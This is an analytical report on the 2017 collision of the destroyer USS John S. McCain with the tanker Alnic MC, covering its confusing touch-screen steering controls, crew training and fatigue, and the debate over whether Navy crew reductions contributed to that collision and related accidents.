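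The Navy removed Benson, Babbitt and the ship's senior enlisted sailor from their posts, along with the commanders of the squadron, the carrier strike group and the Seventh Fleet. The officer of the deck pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The Navy also criminally charged Benson and the officer in charge of the combat information center, but dropped the charges after a judge disqualified the admiral overseeing the cases for working with prosecutors, ProPublica reported.

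## What went wrong aboard the John S. McCain?

The destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017 when it turned left across the tanker's bow, and the two ships collided at 05:24. Just over three minutes before the collision, someone on the destroyer's bridge had apparently moved control of the steering to another console by mistake. The steering worked throughout, but the crew thought it had failed, and they made the turn sharper while trying to recover it.

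The US Navy's collision report gives a timeline to the second. Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, which published its findings in *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), had the tanker's data recorder but relied on the US Navy and Coast Guard for information about events aboard the destroyer. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for ProPublica in 2019, also read a confidential Navy report and transcripts of interviews with the crew.

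### Steering by touch screen

In 2016, the Navy replaced the John S. McCain's traditional steering controls with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, developed by the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. The helmsman still had a wheel, but sailors now set the speed by moving sliders on a touch screen. They used on-screen menus to transfer steering or speed control from one station to another.

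The crew could steer from five stations. Four were on the bridge: the helm, the lee helm next to it, a forward helm station, and a command and control station. The fifth, called aft steering, was near the stern and was mainly for emergencies. The helmsman usually controlled both steering and speed, but the lee helmsman could take over the throttles.

In the system's normal, computer-assisted mode, steering moved from one station to another only after two sailors had each pressed a button to acknowledge the transfer. This prevented one person from transferring steering with a single mistaken tap.

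Backup manual mode removed this safeguard. It sent the helmsman's orders through analogue circuits instead of the steering computer, and it let a sailor at any other station take the steering without the helmsman's agreement. This feature was meant for emergencies such as an attack that destroyed the bridge, when sailors elsewhere would have to steer without waiting for approval from a bridge crew who might be dead. But it also meant that a sailor at the lee helm, the console next to the helmsman's, could take the steering by accident.

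The destroyer had two propeller shafts, one on each side. Their throttles were normally "ganged", or linked, so that moving one slider changed the speed of both shafts. Sailors had to transfer control of the shafts between stations one at a time, which unlinked the throttles. The sailor at the new station then had to tick a box to link them again.

The helm and aft steering each had a large red override button that brought steering control to the station where it was pressed. Miller and colleagues found that many of the crew wrongly believed the button on the bridge sent control to the stern.

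### Why the captain chose backup manual mode

Commander Alfredo Sanchez, the captain, had stopped trusting the new system. It kept reporting steering problems, most of which were false alarms. Technicians who came aboard in January 2017 could not reproduce one kind of system crash, but told him that the potential for such failures was "inherent". By March, his engineers were calling the system "unstable". In August, it issued 63 alerts, most of them about steering. The destroyer was on its way to Singapore partly so that programmers could examine the system.

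The ship also had no technician specially trained on the system, because headquarters had waived the requirement for one during a staff shortage. The executive officer told investigators that the crew usually responded to faults by rebooting.

At about 04:35 on 21 August, the system gave another false alarm, and Sanchez ordered the helmsman to switch to backup manual mode. He and two other captains in Japan had discussed the system and agreed that its automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. He apparently did not realise that backup mode also removed the protection against accidental transfers. The ship's copy of the Navy's manual was three years out of date, and according to ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, the manual did not fully explain how to divide steering and speed between two stations in backup mode.

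The false alarms therefore contributed to the accident even though the system did not fail that morning. They led Sanchez to choose the mode in which one sailor could take control of the steering alone. They also made it easy for the bridge team to believe the helmsman when he reported a steering failure 45 minutes later.

### Fourteen people on the bridge

The bridge had a full team of 14, including Sanchez, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. Crew cuts may have affected the rest of the ship, but the bridge was not short of people. The sailors at the controls, however, had little experience using them.

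The sailor at the helm had joined the Navy that February and had steered the destroyer by himself only six times. He had been on lookout duty and offered to take over for a few minutes so the regular helmsman could eat. He could remember splitting control of steering and speed with another sailor only once or twice before.

Japan-based ships borrowed sailors from one another to fill vacancies. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate who supervised both sailors were on loan from the cruiser Antietam, which was under repair after running aground in January. The Antietam's console was very different from the McCain's. According to Miller and colleagues, the boatswain's mate told investigators that he had no formal training on the McCain's console, only a brief run-through from other chiefs.

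The chief petty officer responsible for training had received only 30 minutes to an hour of instruction on the system. He cleared the sailors from the Antietam for watch without proper training, partly because they were already qualified on their old ship and partly because the John S. McCain had so much work. The US Navy found that even the most senior officer responsible for training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between consoles.

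The loans cannot explain all of this confusion. According to TechSpot, the NTSB found that permanent crew members also misunderstood the controls, which it considered a sign of a more basic problem with training and qualification. The US Navy separately acknowledged that nobody on the bridge, including the captain and executive officer, was properly trained to operate the console during a steering emergency.

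The bridge team was also tired. Its members had averaged 4.9 hours of sleep in the previous 24 hours, and the lee helmsman had not slept the night before, according to Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019). The NTSB criticised the ship's rotating watch schedule, which kept changing when sailors worked and slept.

Sanchez had heard that sailors on the Fitzgerald were working 100-hour weeks before its collision, and he wanted his own crew to get an extra hour of rest before entering port. So he delayed the Sea and Anchor Detail, a larger watch team with specialised navigation and ship-handling qualifications, until 06:00, although the destroyer would enter the strait's traffic lanes at about 05:20. His executive officer, navigator and operations officer had all recommended calling the team earlier, and the delay broke Navy policy for narrow or congested approaches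 to port.

The larger team would have put an expert helmsman and a qualified engineering sailor at the two consoles where the mistakes occurred. The US Navy concluded that a collision would have been unlikely if they had been there in time. That is plausible, but less certain given the crew's widespread ignorance of the system, because an expert helmsman might also have misunderstood the red button. Delaying the larger team may not have given its sailors much more rest either. Reveille was at 05:00, so many of them were probably awake when the destroyer entered the strait without them.

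The plan was also risky because every important watch station would have changed hands at 06:00, in the middle of the traffic lanes and half an hour before a pilot was due to board. The officer of the deck and the conning officer, who had central roles on the bridge before the change, had missed the previous afternoon's briefing on the passage.

### From the captain's order to the collision

The moon had set and the sky was overcast, but the sea was calm. Sanchez had been on the bridge since 01:15 and the executive officer since 04:30. At 05:00, the navigator reported that the ship was behind schedule and recommended going faster. By 05:14, it was making 20 knots and overtaking merchant ships, some as close as 600 yards.

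The crew had a poor picture of the traffic. Shortly after 04:36, they turned off automatic tracking on the surface search radar and began tracking other ships manually, as the Fitzgerald's crew had done. One of the destroyer's surface search radars was out of order. At about 05:20, supervisors reported that the display of ships' identification signals was so cluttered that it was "useless". The watch detected the Alnic MC by radar at 04:54, but nobody discussed how to manoeuvre around the tanker and the ships near it.

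At 05:19, Sanchez noticed that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course while adjusting the speed. The helmsman was using one to four degrees of right rudder to counter the current. Sanchez ordered the lee helmsman to take over speed control, which he had not discussed with the team beforehand. The table follows the US Navy's timeline.

| Time | Who controlled the steering | Throttles | Movement of the destroyer |
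|---|---|---|---|
| 05:20:39 | The lee helm takes control; nobody notices | Linked, at the helm | The rudder moves to the centre |
| 05:20:47 | Lee helm | The lee helm takes the port throttle only | The ship begins to drift left |
| 05:21:00 | Lee helm; the helmsman reports a loss of steering | Divided between two stations | Turning left at 0.26 degrees a second, 582 yards from the tanker |
| 05:22:04 | Lee helm | The lee helm takes the starboard throttle, then slows only the port shaft | Turning at about 0.25 degrees a second |
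| 05:23:01 | Aft steering | Port slow, starboard fast | Turning at about 0.5 degrees a second, 368 yards from the tanker |
| 05:23:16 | Helm | Port slow, starboard fast | Still turning left |
| 05:23:24 | Helm | The lee helmsman matches the two shafts | Turning at 0.54 degrees a second |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering | Matched | Still turning left |
| 05:23:44 | Aft steering | Matched | Right rudder nearly stops the turn |
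| 05:23:58 | Aft steering | Matched | Collision |

The first mistake removed the right rudder that had been holding the ship on course. Nobody at the lee helm was ordering any rudder angle, so the rudder moved to the centre and the destroyer began to veer left. The helmsman turned his wheel to stop the veer, got no response, and reported a loss of steering, as he had been trained to do.

Nobody knows exactly how the steering moved to the lee helm. The helmsman, the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate all denied touching a control that could have transferred it. Investigators ruled out a malfunction because the system's digital logs showed none. The NTSB concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken control by accident. This explanation fits backup manual mode, in which the lee helm could take control without the helmsman's agreement. But it depends on the logs of a system with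 a history of faults.

The second mistake began while the boatswain's mate was transferring the throttles to the lee helm. He had transferred only the port throttle when the helmsman reported the loss of steering and someone told the boatswain's mate to announce the emergency. Control of the starboard throttle passed to the lee helm more than a minute later. The lee helmsman said he transferred it himself, while the helmsman remembered doing it with the boatswain's mate's advice. The lee helmsman also remembered ticking the box to link the throttles, but Navy and NTSB analysts found that they remained separate.

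When Sanchez ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, the lee helmsman therefore slowed only the port shaft. The starboard shaft kept driving the ship at about 20 knots for more than a minute and pushed its bow to the left, roughly doubling the rate of turn. At 05:22:45 the executive officer noticed that the ship was not slowing as expected, and Sanchez ordered 5 knots. Nobody realised the cause until the lee helmsman matched the shafts at 05:23:24.

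Meanwhile, the conning officer had ordered the helmsman to switch to other steering machinery, which could not help because the machinery was not at fault. The ship had no complete list of who should go to aft steering in an emergency, and the first sailor arrived at 05:21:55. Aft steering took control at 05:23:01. A sailor then pressed the red button on the bridge, believing it would send control aft, but it returned control to the bridge. Aft steering regained control 11 seconds later.

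When sailors at aft steering took control to try to save the ship, their console was set to order 33 degrees of left rudder. This briefly swung the rudder the wrong way and turned the ship further towards the tanker. The US Navy blamed the sailor at the console for not checking the rudder position before taking control. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau attributed the order to a steering test that the sailors at aft steering had just carried out.

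The NTSB found that the crew would have recovered the steering, and probably avoided the collision, if someone had pressed the red button at the helm when the helmsman first reported the problem. The button was within reach for nearly three minutes. A sailor pressed it 42 seconds before the collision, but for the wrong reason, and the bridge then gave up control again.

The bridge team also failed to warn nearby ships by radio or sound the danger signal, though at 05:22 it switched on two red lights to indicate that the destroyer could not manoeuvre. By about 05:23, a lookout was reporting how fast the destroyer was approaching the tanker, and the combat information center relayed the report to the bridge. The bridge and the combat information center were communicating, unlike on the Fitzgerald, but too late to help.

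### What the operators could see

Both the helm and the lee helm had an indicator showing which station controlled steering, a small box with green text only slightly larger than ordinary print in a word processor. The lee helmsman had no reason to look at it because he thought he was responsible only for speed. The helmsman could have looked, but he had been trained to report an unresponsive wheel as a steering failure.

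The sliders for the two shafts and the small box for linking them were also on the screen. With two mechanical levers, a sailor can feel whether they are level, and a supervisor can see their positions from a few feet away. On a touch screen, someone has to read the settings. The NTSB considered the lack of these physical cues a serious weakness, according to Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*. No supervisor was checking how the lee helmsman carried out his orders.

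Sanchez remembered staring at an indicator that showed the rudder at zero while the ship swung left. The reading was correct, and he could have inferred from it that something other than the rudder was turning the ship, but both he and the executive officer were concentrating on the apparent steering failure.

ProPublica later built a three-dimensional model of the consoles from manuals, photographs and interviews. Its journalists concluded that it was very easy to miss which station had control and whether the throttles were linked. They also found that the Navy's manual did not mention the box for linking the throttles. The model usefully illustrates the consoles but does not test how trained sailors perform. Its makers did not know many of the conditions aboard that morning and had to estimate some, such as the ship's heading.

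### Ten deaths in one compartment

The tanker's bow tore a hole 28 feet across in the destroyer's port side and crushed a sleeping compartment below the waterline from 15 feet wide to five. The compartment probably flooded in less than a minute. Twelve sailors were inside and two escaped. One of them swam out through wreckage and fuel, and said that a drill in leaving the compartment blindfolded had been essential to his escape.

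The collision injured another 48 sailors. Rescuers in the compartment above used an axe, a crowbar and a pulley to free the last trapped man after about an hour. As on the Fitzgerald, the crew handled the damage far better than they had handled the ship before the collision. They had drilled regularly for flooding but had hardly practised moving control between consoles.

### The Navy and the NTSB disagree about the cause

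The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the collision was the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the destroyer, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge operating procedures. It named three contributing factors: the bridge team's loss of situational awareness, its failure to follow emergency procedures for a loss of steering, and the use of backup manual mode for steering.

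The NTSB later judged the Navy less harshly for the Fitzgerald collision, which it attributed mainly to the bridge team, naming Navy oversight only as a contributing factor. The difference seems justified, because the Fitzgerald's officers broke a rule about giving way that every watch officer is supposed to know, whereas the John S. McCain's sailors were using equipment that the Navy had not properly taught them to operate.

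The NTSB also found that the design of the touch-screen controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision", according to the full list of 27 findings reproduced by PassageMaker. It found that the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer steering or thrust between stations. The bridge team, especially the lee helmsman, was acutely fatigued, which affected its awareness and its response to the apparent emergency.

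The NTSB's statement of probable cause includes backup manual mode but not screen design or fatigue. The NTSB may still have considered both important, and it treated poor training, procedures and management of fatigue as failures of Navy oversight. But the evidence does not show how much each contributed. A rested lee helmsman might have noticed that one shaft was still running fast, but might also have missed it without understanding the throttle link.

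In its own collision report, the US Navy said the accident happened because the crew lost awareness after making mistakes with the controls, did not follow the rules of the sea, and knew too little about the system. It held Sanchez responsible for many of the bad decisions but acknowledged that nobody was fully responsible. Two years later, a Navy spokesman told Miller and colleagues that human error had been compounded by "complacency, indifference, non-compliance, overconfidence and disregard for watchstanding requirements".

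Some of the evidence supports the Navy's criticism. Sanchez overruled three officers about the larger watch team, two important watchstanders missed a briefing, and the training chief cleared sailors who had not been trained. But "complacency" does not describe Sanchez's conduct very well. He had been on the bridge for four hours, and he made his two most damaging decisions to rest the crew and avoid a system he thought unreliable. The Navy also had not written instructions for transferring control, so sailors had none to follow.

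The Navy was also inconsistent about dividing the controls. Its report called Sanchez's transfer of speed to the lee helm "an abnormal operating condition". But after the accident, Navy engineers told every destroyer captain to divide steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the new system. They also warned that the system's flexibility could lead to accidental transfers. Sanchez's order was therefore reasonable in itself, but he gave it without preparation in close traffic, which the NTSB found had increased the risk of an accident.

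The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, whose inquiry was not meant to assign blame, attributed the turn to a series of mistakes after the transfer. It concluded that the crew probably lacked the necessary knowledge because of inadequate training. It considered dividing the two tasks normal in busy waters, and it described the controls without criticising their design. Nobody on the bridge checked whether the steering had actually failed. The bureau suggested that a strict chain of command may have led sailors to concentrate on their own tasks and made them less likely to question what was happening.

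The bureau's evidence about the tanker, the Alnic MC, is its most independent. Company rules required five people on the tanker's bridge in the strait, but there were three. The ship was on autopilot. Its master saw the destroyer turn, assumed a fast warship would pass safely ahead, and reduced the engines to half speed only 14 seconds before the collision. The bureau thought stopping the engines earlier might have prevented the collision or lessened the damage. In a simulator, another mariner also slowed down instead of turning, but ordered the engines full astern.

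The NTSB was more forgiving, concluding that the tanker's master could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time and that more people on his bridge would probably not have changed the outcome. This seems the better judgment, because the destroyer was overtaking the tanker and gave it little warning, and the tanker was right to hold its course at first. The US Navy's report is also wrong that neither ship tried to make contact by radio. The tanker's recorder captured its master calling the destroyer at 05:21:17 on the channel used by Singapore's pilots, but no reply.

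The Navy fired Sanchez and his executive officer. It charged Sanchez with homicide but dropped the charge before trial, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The training chief pleaded guilty to the same offence, partly for failing to understand the system he taught. Miller and colleagues found that nobody responsible for developing the system or putting it on destroyers had faced any known consequences by the end of 2019.

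### How the Navy bought the system

The Navy began looking for the new bridge system in the early 2000s, when it was also cutting crews. A destroyer's bridge could hold a dozen or more sailors, and the new system was supposed to let as few as three run the bridge. The Navy told Congress that the "key benefit" was operating with fewer watchstanders, along with less work for them and safer navigation.

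In July 2008, the Navy announced an initial contract with Northrop Grumman worth just under $7 million. The first destroyer with the system, the John Paul Jones, sailed in 2011. Each installation took months and more than three miles of cable, so the Navy could refit only three or four ships a year. Northrop Grumman kept changing the system in the meantime, which left destroyers with different versions. A sailor who had learned the controls on one ship could find unfamiliar ones on the next.

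In 2014, three years before the collision, Navy officials found that one component of the system malfunctioned if it tracked more than 150 ships. They told crews to delete some of the tracked ships before reaching that number, and to disconnect the feed of identification signals if it overloaded the system. Some technicians disabled the touch screen so that accidental taps would not move the rudder. Yet Miller and colleagues found that the Navy's database of major equipment problems contained no reports mentioning the system until 2018. Because the workarounds let the ships keep sailing, the faults did not attract senior officers' attention.

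The John S. McCain was the first Seventh Fleet ship to receive the system. The fleet was a poor place to introduce a new version because ships in Japan had no dedicated training period.

In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses the collision to argue that military software accidents often begin with how the armed services buy software. Contractors may develop it with little input from operators until final testing, when the basic design is hard to change. According to one older theory, accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts closely affect each other. According to another, organisations can prevent them through experience, flexible authority and a strong safety culture. Ding objects that scholars applying these theories to military software have considered only what happens after the software enters service.

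Ding also argues that the Navy defined software failure too narrowly, as code that does not meet its specification. By that definition, the John S. McCain's system worked. But software that meets its specification can still have a confusing screen or let one person make a dangerous change. The Navy's Comprehensive Review partly accepted this point, criticising designers for adding automation to save money "without considering the effect to operators" trained on older equipment.

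The purchase convincingly explains why the controls were confusing, but it does not fully explain the collision. Other destroyers had used the system for six years without a major accident. That is only weak evidence that the system was safe, but it suggests that the design was most dangerous when combined with poor training, backup manual mode and heavy traffic.

### The return to physical throttles

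The Navy decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers. Task & Purpose reported that sailors in a survey overwhelmingly preferred physical controls to touch screens. The NTSB had noted that aircraft and most Navy vessels still used mechanical throttles. It recommended that the Navy follow established design principles when modernising steering and other complex systems.

Physical throttles would make the second mistake of 21 August much easier to notice, because two levers at different positions show that the shafts are running at different speeds. They would not by themselves prevent an unnoticed transfer of steering, for which the Navy relies more on training and the simplified touch screens it planned to install with the throttles. Since autumn 2018, captains have had to certify that their crews can transfer control between stations.

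The Navy planned to begin the refits with the destroyer Ramage in summer 2020, and the Ted Stevens was to be the first new destroyer built with physical throttles. In December 2019, Miller and colleagues reported that the Navy would refit 32 existing destroyers over the next seven years, until about late 2026. Northrop Grumman, which had developed the original system, won the job of installing the improved one. These were plans, so they do not show how many destroyers now have the new controls.

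## Did smaller crews cause the collisions?

In 2024, GAO wrote that crewing shortfalls had "contributed to" the fatal collisions of 2017. The argument is that with fewer sailors aboard, each one has more work and less time to sleep, and the experienced ones have less time to teach. The people on watch are then more tired and less skilled, so they are more likely to overlook a nearby ship or respond to it badly.

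"Smaller crews" can mean that the Navy required fewer sailors on each ship or that required positions were unfilled. Optimal manning cut the required number of enlisted sailors on a destroyer by 20 percent between 2001 and 2009. By 2016, the Navy had restored some of the positions but was short of people to fill them. Vacancies in 2016 could have contributed to a collision even if the original cuts did not. GAO was describing a shortfall when it said that the Navy assigned fewer sailors than ships needed to operate safely.

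### Which links have been measured

The best data are on workload. Rodney and colleagues found that the total hours destroyer crews reported spending on repairs rose by 75 percent in about ten years, while the hours per sailor doubled. Most of the increase per sailor came from the extra work, since each sailor's share would have risen by 75 percent even if crews had stayed the same size. The figures end in 2008 and leave out watches, training and cleaning, so they do not show how hard anyone on the Fitzgerald or the John S. McCain was working in 2017.

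The evidence that smaller crews reduced sailors' sleep is mostly indirect. Sailors slept 28 percent less than the Navy's standard week allows, and the US Navy's Comprehensive Review said vacancies can add to fatigue because the remaining sailors try to do a full crew's work. But the review did not compare sleep on ships with more and fewer vacancies. A retired captain, writing on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog in December 2017, pointed out that the Navy's unfilled jobs at sea had risen from 1,500 to 6,500 in 12 months and called this a root cause of the fatigue. The increase fits the timing of the collisions, but the figure covers the whole Navy rather than these two ships.

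The evidence on how crew size affected training comes mainly from interviews. Leaders of 11 ships told GAO in 2010 that smaller crews had fewer people to train newcomers. The Fitzgerald's lack of a chief quartermaster is a documented example, but one missing specialist does not mean the whole crew was too small.

Laboratory research clearly shows that tired people miss things, and investigators recorded the mistakes on both bridges almost minute by minute, but they could not measure how much fatigue contributed to any particular mistake. The weakest step in the argument is therefore the link between a heavy workload across the fleet and what individual sailors knew, and how tired they were, at the time of each collision.

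### Equipment faults and crew size

Rodney and colleagues also compared the size of cruiser, destroyer and frigate crews with the number of open equipment faults in the least serious reporting category. These are faults that a crew cannot correct within 48 hours and that slightly degrade one of the ship's main missions or seriously degrade a secondary one. The number of faults tended to rise as crews shrank, with a correlation of −0.87 (−1 would be a perfect inverse linear relationship).

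The calculation used only nine observations. Even if these were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.5 to −0.97. They were probably not independent, because crew sizes and fault counts both change gradually. Two quantities that drift in opposite directions for several years will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other.

Open faults rose especially sharply on amphibious ships after 2006, although dock landing ships, a type of amphibious ship, had lost only 6 or 7 percent of their enlisted crews, compared with 21 to 23 percent on destroyers. Reported repair work on the older type of dock landing ship more than doubled in ten years. Smaller crews therefore cannot explain most of the increase on those ships. Cuts to repair workshops ashore and the loss of seniority, which was greatest on amphibious ships, may have mattered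 more.

Equipment faults are also only indirectly relevant to the collisions. The US Navy's Comprehensive Review concluded that the condition of equipment caused none of the four accidents in 2017. That seems to understate the role of equipment in the Fitzgerald's collision, given the broken radar controls and the laptop that kept crashing. But the officer of the deck had enough warning to slow down even without this equipment.

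### Accident counts

GAO counted serious accidents on cruisers and destroyers. Class A accidents involved serious injury or at least $1 million in damage, and Class B accidents involved at least $200,000 in damage.

| Fiscal year | Class A | Class B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2002 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2003 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2004 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2005 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2006 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
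| 2007 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2008 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2009 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

GAO found no definite trend because the numbers were so small. There were seven accidents in the first three years and 13 in the last three. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The timing also does not fit the cuts well. Accidents peaked at 18 between 2004 and 2006, when crews were still shrinking, and fell to three in 2008, when the cuts took full effect.

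The accident counts do not show that the cuts were safe. GAO did not examine the circumstances of each accident or adjust the totals for the number of ships or their time at sea. An increase in the risk of collision could easily go unnoticed in totals that also include fires, injuries and other damage. Sailors told GAO that smaller crews might eventually lead to more accidents, but they did not say when or how, so the 2017 collisions are only weak evidence that they were right.

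### The Navy had already begun to rebuild crews

The Navy announced the end of optimal manning in 2011, and its Comprehensive Review dates the return to earlier crewing practices to 2013. By 2017, the Fitzgerald had 315 people aboard, including a few dozen officers. The average destroyer had 290 enlisted sailors in 2001, which is close to the Fitzgerald's enlisted crew, so the cuts probably didn't cause the collision simply by leaving too few people aboard.

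The John S. McCain had a crew of 280, according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*. Excluding officers, the crew was probably closer to the 2009 average of 240 enlisted sailors than to the 2001 average, so the objection is weaker for this ship.

Adding positions does not immediately restore experience. A sailor the Navy did not train at sea in 2006 could not be an experienced petty officer in 2017. The Comprehensive Review also found that, after nine years of working with smaller crews, ships received no clear guidance on how to change their watches when the extra sailors returned. It found that the Navy had not reassessed which watch stations were needed to track nearby vessels.

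The Fitzgerald had no starboard lookout, which is the most direct connection between optimal manning and what happened on its bridge. A lookout there might have helped, but the officer of the deck did not slow down even after a colleague pointed out the ACX Crystal.

### The John S. McCain had a full bridge

The Naval Safety Command describes the 14 people on the John S. McCain's bridge as a full team. Three of them were on loan from the Antietam. According to the US Navy's Comprehensive Review, they were there to get time at sea for their own qualifications while the Antietam was under repair, so their presence does not show that the destroyer was short of people.

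The bridge was fully manned, but its crew was tired and badly trained. The review also found that optimal manning had affected the bridge through the new steering system, because the documents and training supplied with it still assumed the small bridge teams of that period. A training-needs assessment sent to the ship before the refit omitted the enlisted sailors who stand watch at the helm.

When a submarine received new systems, the Navy listed the watch qualifications that would no longer be valid and set out a plan for sailors to requalify. Surface ships had no equivalent process. Aboard the John S. McCain, two of the borrowed watchstanders, the boatswain's mate and the junior officer of the deck, had qualification dates that matched the day they arrived.

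This is good evidence that the Navy's effort to reduce crew sizes shaped the John S. McCain's controls and training, but not that the ship had too few sailors.

### Merchant ships manage with two dozen people

The ACX Crystal had a crew of 20 and the Alnic MC had 24. If merchant ships can cross the same waters with so few people, a destroyer with around 300 does not seem short-handed.

The comparison with merchant ships shows that steering a ship safely takes only a few people. But merchant crews have none of a warship's other work, so a destroyer can have far more people and still have too few for its workload. Merchant officers must also demonstrate navigation and ship-handling skills to an international standard before they advance.

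Merchant crews make similar mistakes. The US Navy's review team visited a maritime training institute that had assessed more than 1,600 merchant mariners. The team reported that 36 percent turned left when a collision was imminent, which is usually the wrong way, and 35 percent could not tune their radar properly. This weakens the case for blaming the crew reductions, because such errors are common among people who have never served on an undermanned destroyer.

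### The investigators did not name crew size

The NTSB did not mention crew size in either statement of probable cause. It blamed the Navy's poor oversight of training for both collisions, and its poor oversight of scheduling and fatigue for the Fitzgerald collision. Navy Times quoted a similar criticism of how the Navy managed fatigue aboard the John S. McCain. If a shortage of sailors contributed, it would have done so largely through fatigue and poor training, so the NTSB's findings are compatible with GAO's.

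They do not confirm GAO's view, however, because the Navy can also exhaust a full crew with a bad schedule or fail to train it. Stars and Stripes' *National Transportation Safety Board report echoes Navy's findings on Fitzgerald collision* notes that the NTSB does not assign fault or blame. The NTSB's silence on crew size therefore neither clears nor counts against the officials who made the cuts.

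GAO's view that crew shortfalls contributed to the collisions deserves some weight because GAO had been auditing Navy crewing for years. But it gave this view as background to an audit of crewing data from 2018 to 2023. It did not investigate the collisions, and its summary does not explain how the shortfalls contributed.

### The Navy blamed decisions aboard the ships

The US Navy said the John S. McCain's collision "resulted primarily from complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". McGrath, who had commanded a similar ship, made a more careful version of this argument in *What We Learned From the Navy's Collision Inquiries* (2017). He accepted that the Navy had serious readiness problems in the Pacific, but found "no smoking gun" connecting them to the collisions. He wrote that both ships were qualified for what they were doing. The Fitzgerald's officer of the deck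 had repeatedly disobeyed a clear order to call the captain, and McGrath found it hard to trace that to the demands on the Seventh Fleet.

One reply is that the Navy's investigators looked mainly at the ships. Paradies (2017), in *Monday Accidents & Lessons Learned*, reports that the inquiries into the individual accidents were meant to examine each unit's performance and did not cover personnel systems, organisation or training. Paradies works for a company that sells a rival method of investigating accidents, but the point about scope is sound, because an inquiry limited to one ship will mostly find mistakes made on that ship.

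The US Navy's Comprehensive Review was broader and came closer to blaming crewing. It concluded that direct readiness funding for the ships in Japan had not contributed to the problems, "with the exception of manpower". It did not say how much manpower had contributed or connect it to a particular decision on either bridge.

McGrath's argument is strong for the Fitzgerald. Fatigue might explain why an officer misjudged one ship, but it does not explain well why she failed to call the captain several times. The argument is less convincing for the John S. McCain, where the captain delayed the expert watch team partly to let the crew sleep. McGrath rightly treats this as a well-meant mistake, but it was also a response to fatigue. The captain also did not want sailors to risk falling overboard while going to their stations in the dark.

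### The rival explanations

The US Navy's Comprehensive Review put much of the blame on operational demand, which had grown beyond what the ships in Japan could meet. Demand and crew size are hard to separate because both affect the hours each sailor works. But the problems predated the surge in missions after 2015. A retired captain who had investigated the destroyer Porter's 2012 collision with a tanker near the Strait of Hormuz wrote on the U.S. Naval Institute's blog that it was "eerie" to read the same findings again five years later.

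Others blame officer training. Crowder, quoted in Professional Mariner, criticised the Navy's 2003 decision to replace its six-month school with compact discs. By 2017, new officers were taking a nine-week classroom course, but the Comprehensive Review found that it taught only about half of the basic theory they needed. They learned the rest aboard ship. The John S. McCain's conning officer, who had joined two months before the collision, had not taken even this course. Poor officer training and small crews therefore make each other worse, because the crew has to teach what the school leaves out.

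*Report on the Fighting Culture of the United States Navy Surface Fleet* emphasised leadership and culture. Two retired officers, Schmidle and Montgomery, led the study for four members of Congress. It was based on 77 long interviews with serving and former Navy personnel, and the interviewers favoured surface officers with long experience at sea. When asked about the collisions together with other incidents, including a fire that destroyed an amphibious ship, 94 percent said the incidents were part of a broader cultural or leadership problem. Only 55 percent thought the incidents were directly connected, while 16 percent did not and 29 percent were unsure. The results are useful evidence of what such people believed, but "culture" is broad enough to explain almost any accident.

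The NTSB, ProPublica's journalists and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding all considered the design of the John S. McCain's controls important. That design is the best-supported explanation of why control of the ship's steering and throttles ended up at the wrong stations. It does not explain the Fitzgerald's collision, in which the officer of the deck gave her orders too late.

### The Antietam and the Lake Champlain

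Two cruisers had accidents earlier in 2017, in which no one died. An explanation that fits only the destroyers probably does not describe a problem across the surface fleet.

On 31 January, the Antietam left its berth in Yokosuka to anchor in Tokyo Bay and take on supplies. The crew noted the strong wind and current in their plan but did not allow for them. The cruiser approached from a different direction than planned. The captain thought it was at most 75 yards from its intended position when ordering the anchor dropped, but it was 114 yards away. A backwards retaining pin delayed the drop, and the crew let out less than half the chain they needed.

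As the USS Antietam drifted towards a shoal, the captain waited until the anchor was up to use more engine power because he feared damaging the sonar dome. Both propellers then struck the bottom. On 21 April, almost two months before the Fitzgerald's collision, the commander of the Pacific surface force endorsed the investigation's findings, according to the U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Grounding of USS Antietam* (2017).

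The Lake Champlain collided with the fishing boat Nam Yang 502 in the Sea of Japan on 9 May, in clear weather in the middle of the day. The cruiser was escorting an aircraft carrier, and its captain had flown to the carrier for a meeting. The boat had kept the same course and speed for over an hour. Lookouts had seen it and radar had detected it, but the cruiser's crew did not track it consistently.

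Just before the collision, two junior operations specialists replaced four who were more senior, who went to eat. At 11:45, the cruiser turned across the boat's path. The officer of the deck delayed, ordered a right turn at 11:50 and then changed it to a left turn. The boat hit the cruiser a minute later, causing only minor damage.

The table draws on the US Navy's comparison of the four accidents.

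| | Antietam | Lake Champlain | Fitzgerald | John S. McCain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home port | Yokosuka | San Diego | Yokosuka | Yokosuka |
| Listed as not fully certified | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Captain on the bridge | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Poor communication between bridge and combat information center | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fatigue or poor fatigue management | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
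| Ineffective training programme | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Lake Champlain was based in the United States, so the lack of a training period for ships based in Japan cannot explain all four accidents. All four ships had passed their navigation certifications, so the "not fully certified" row is less informative than it looks.

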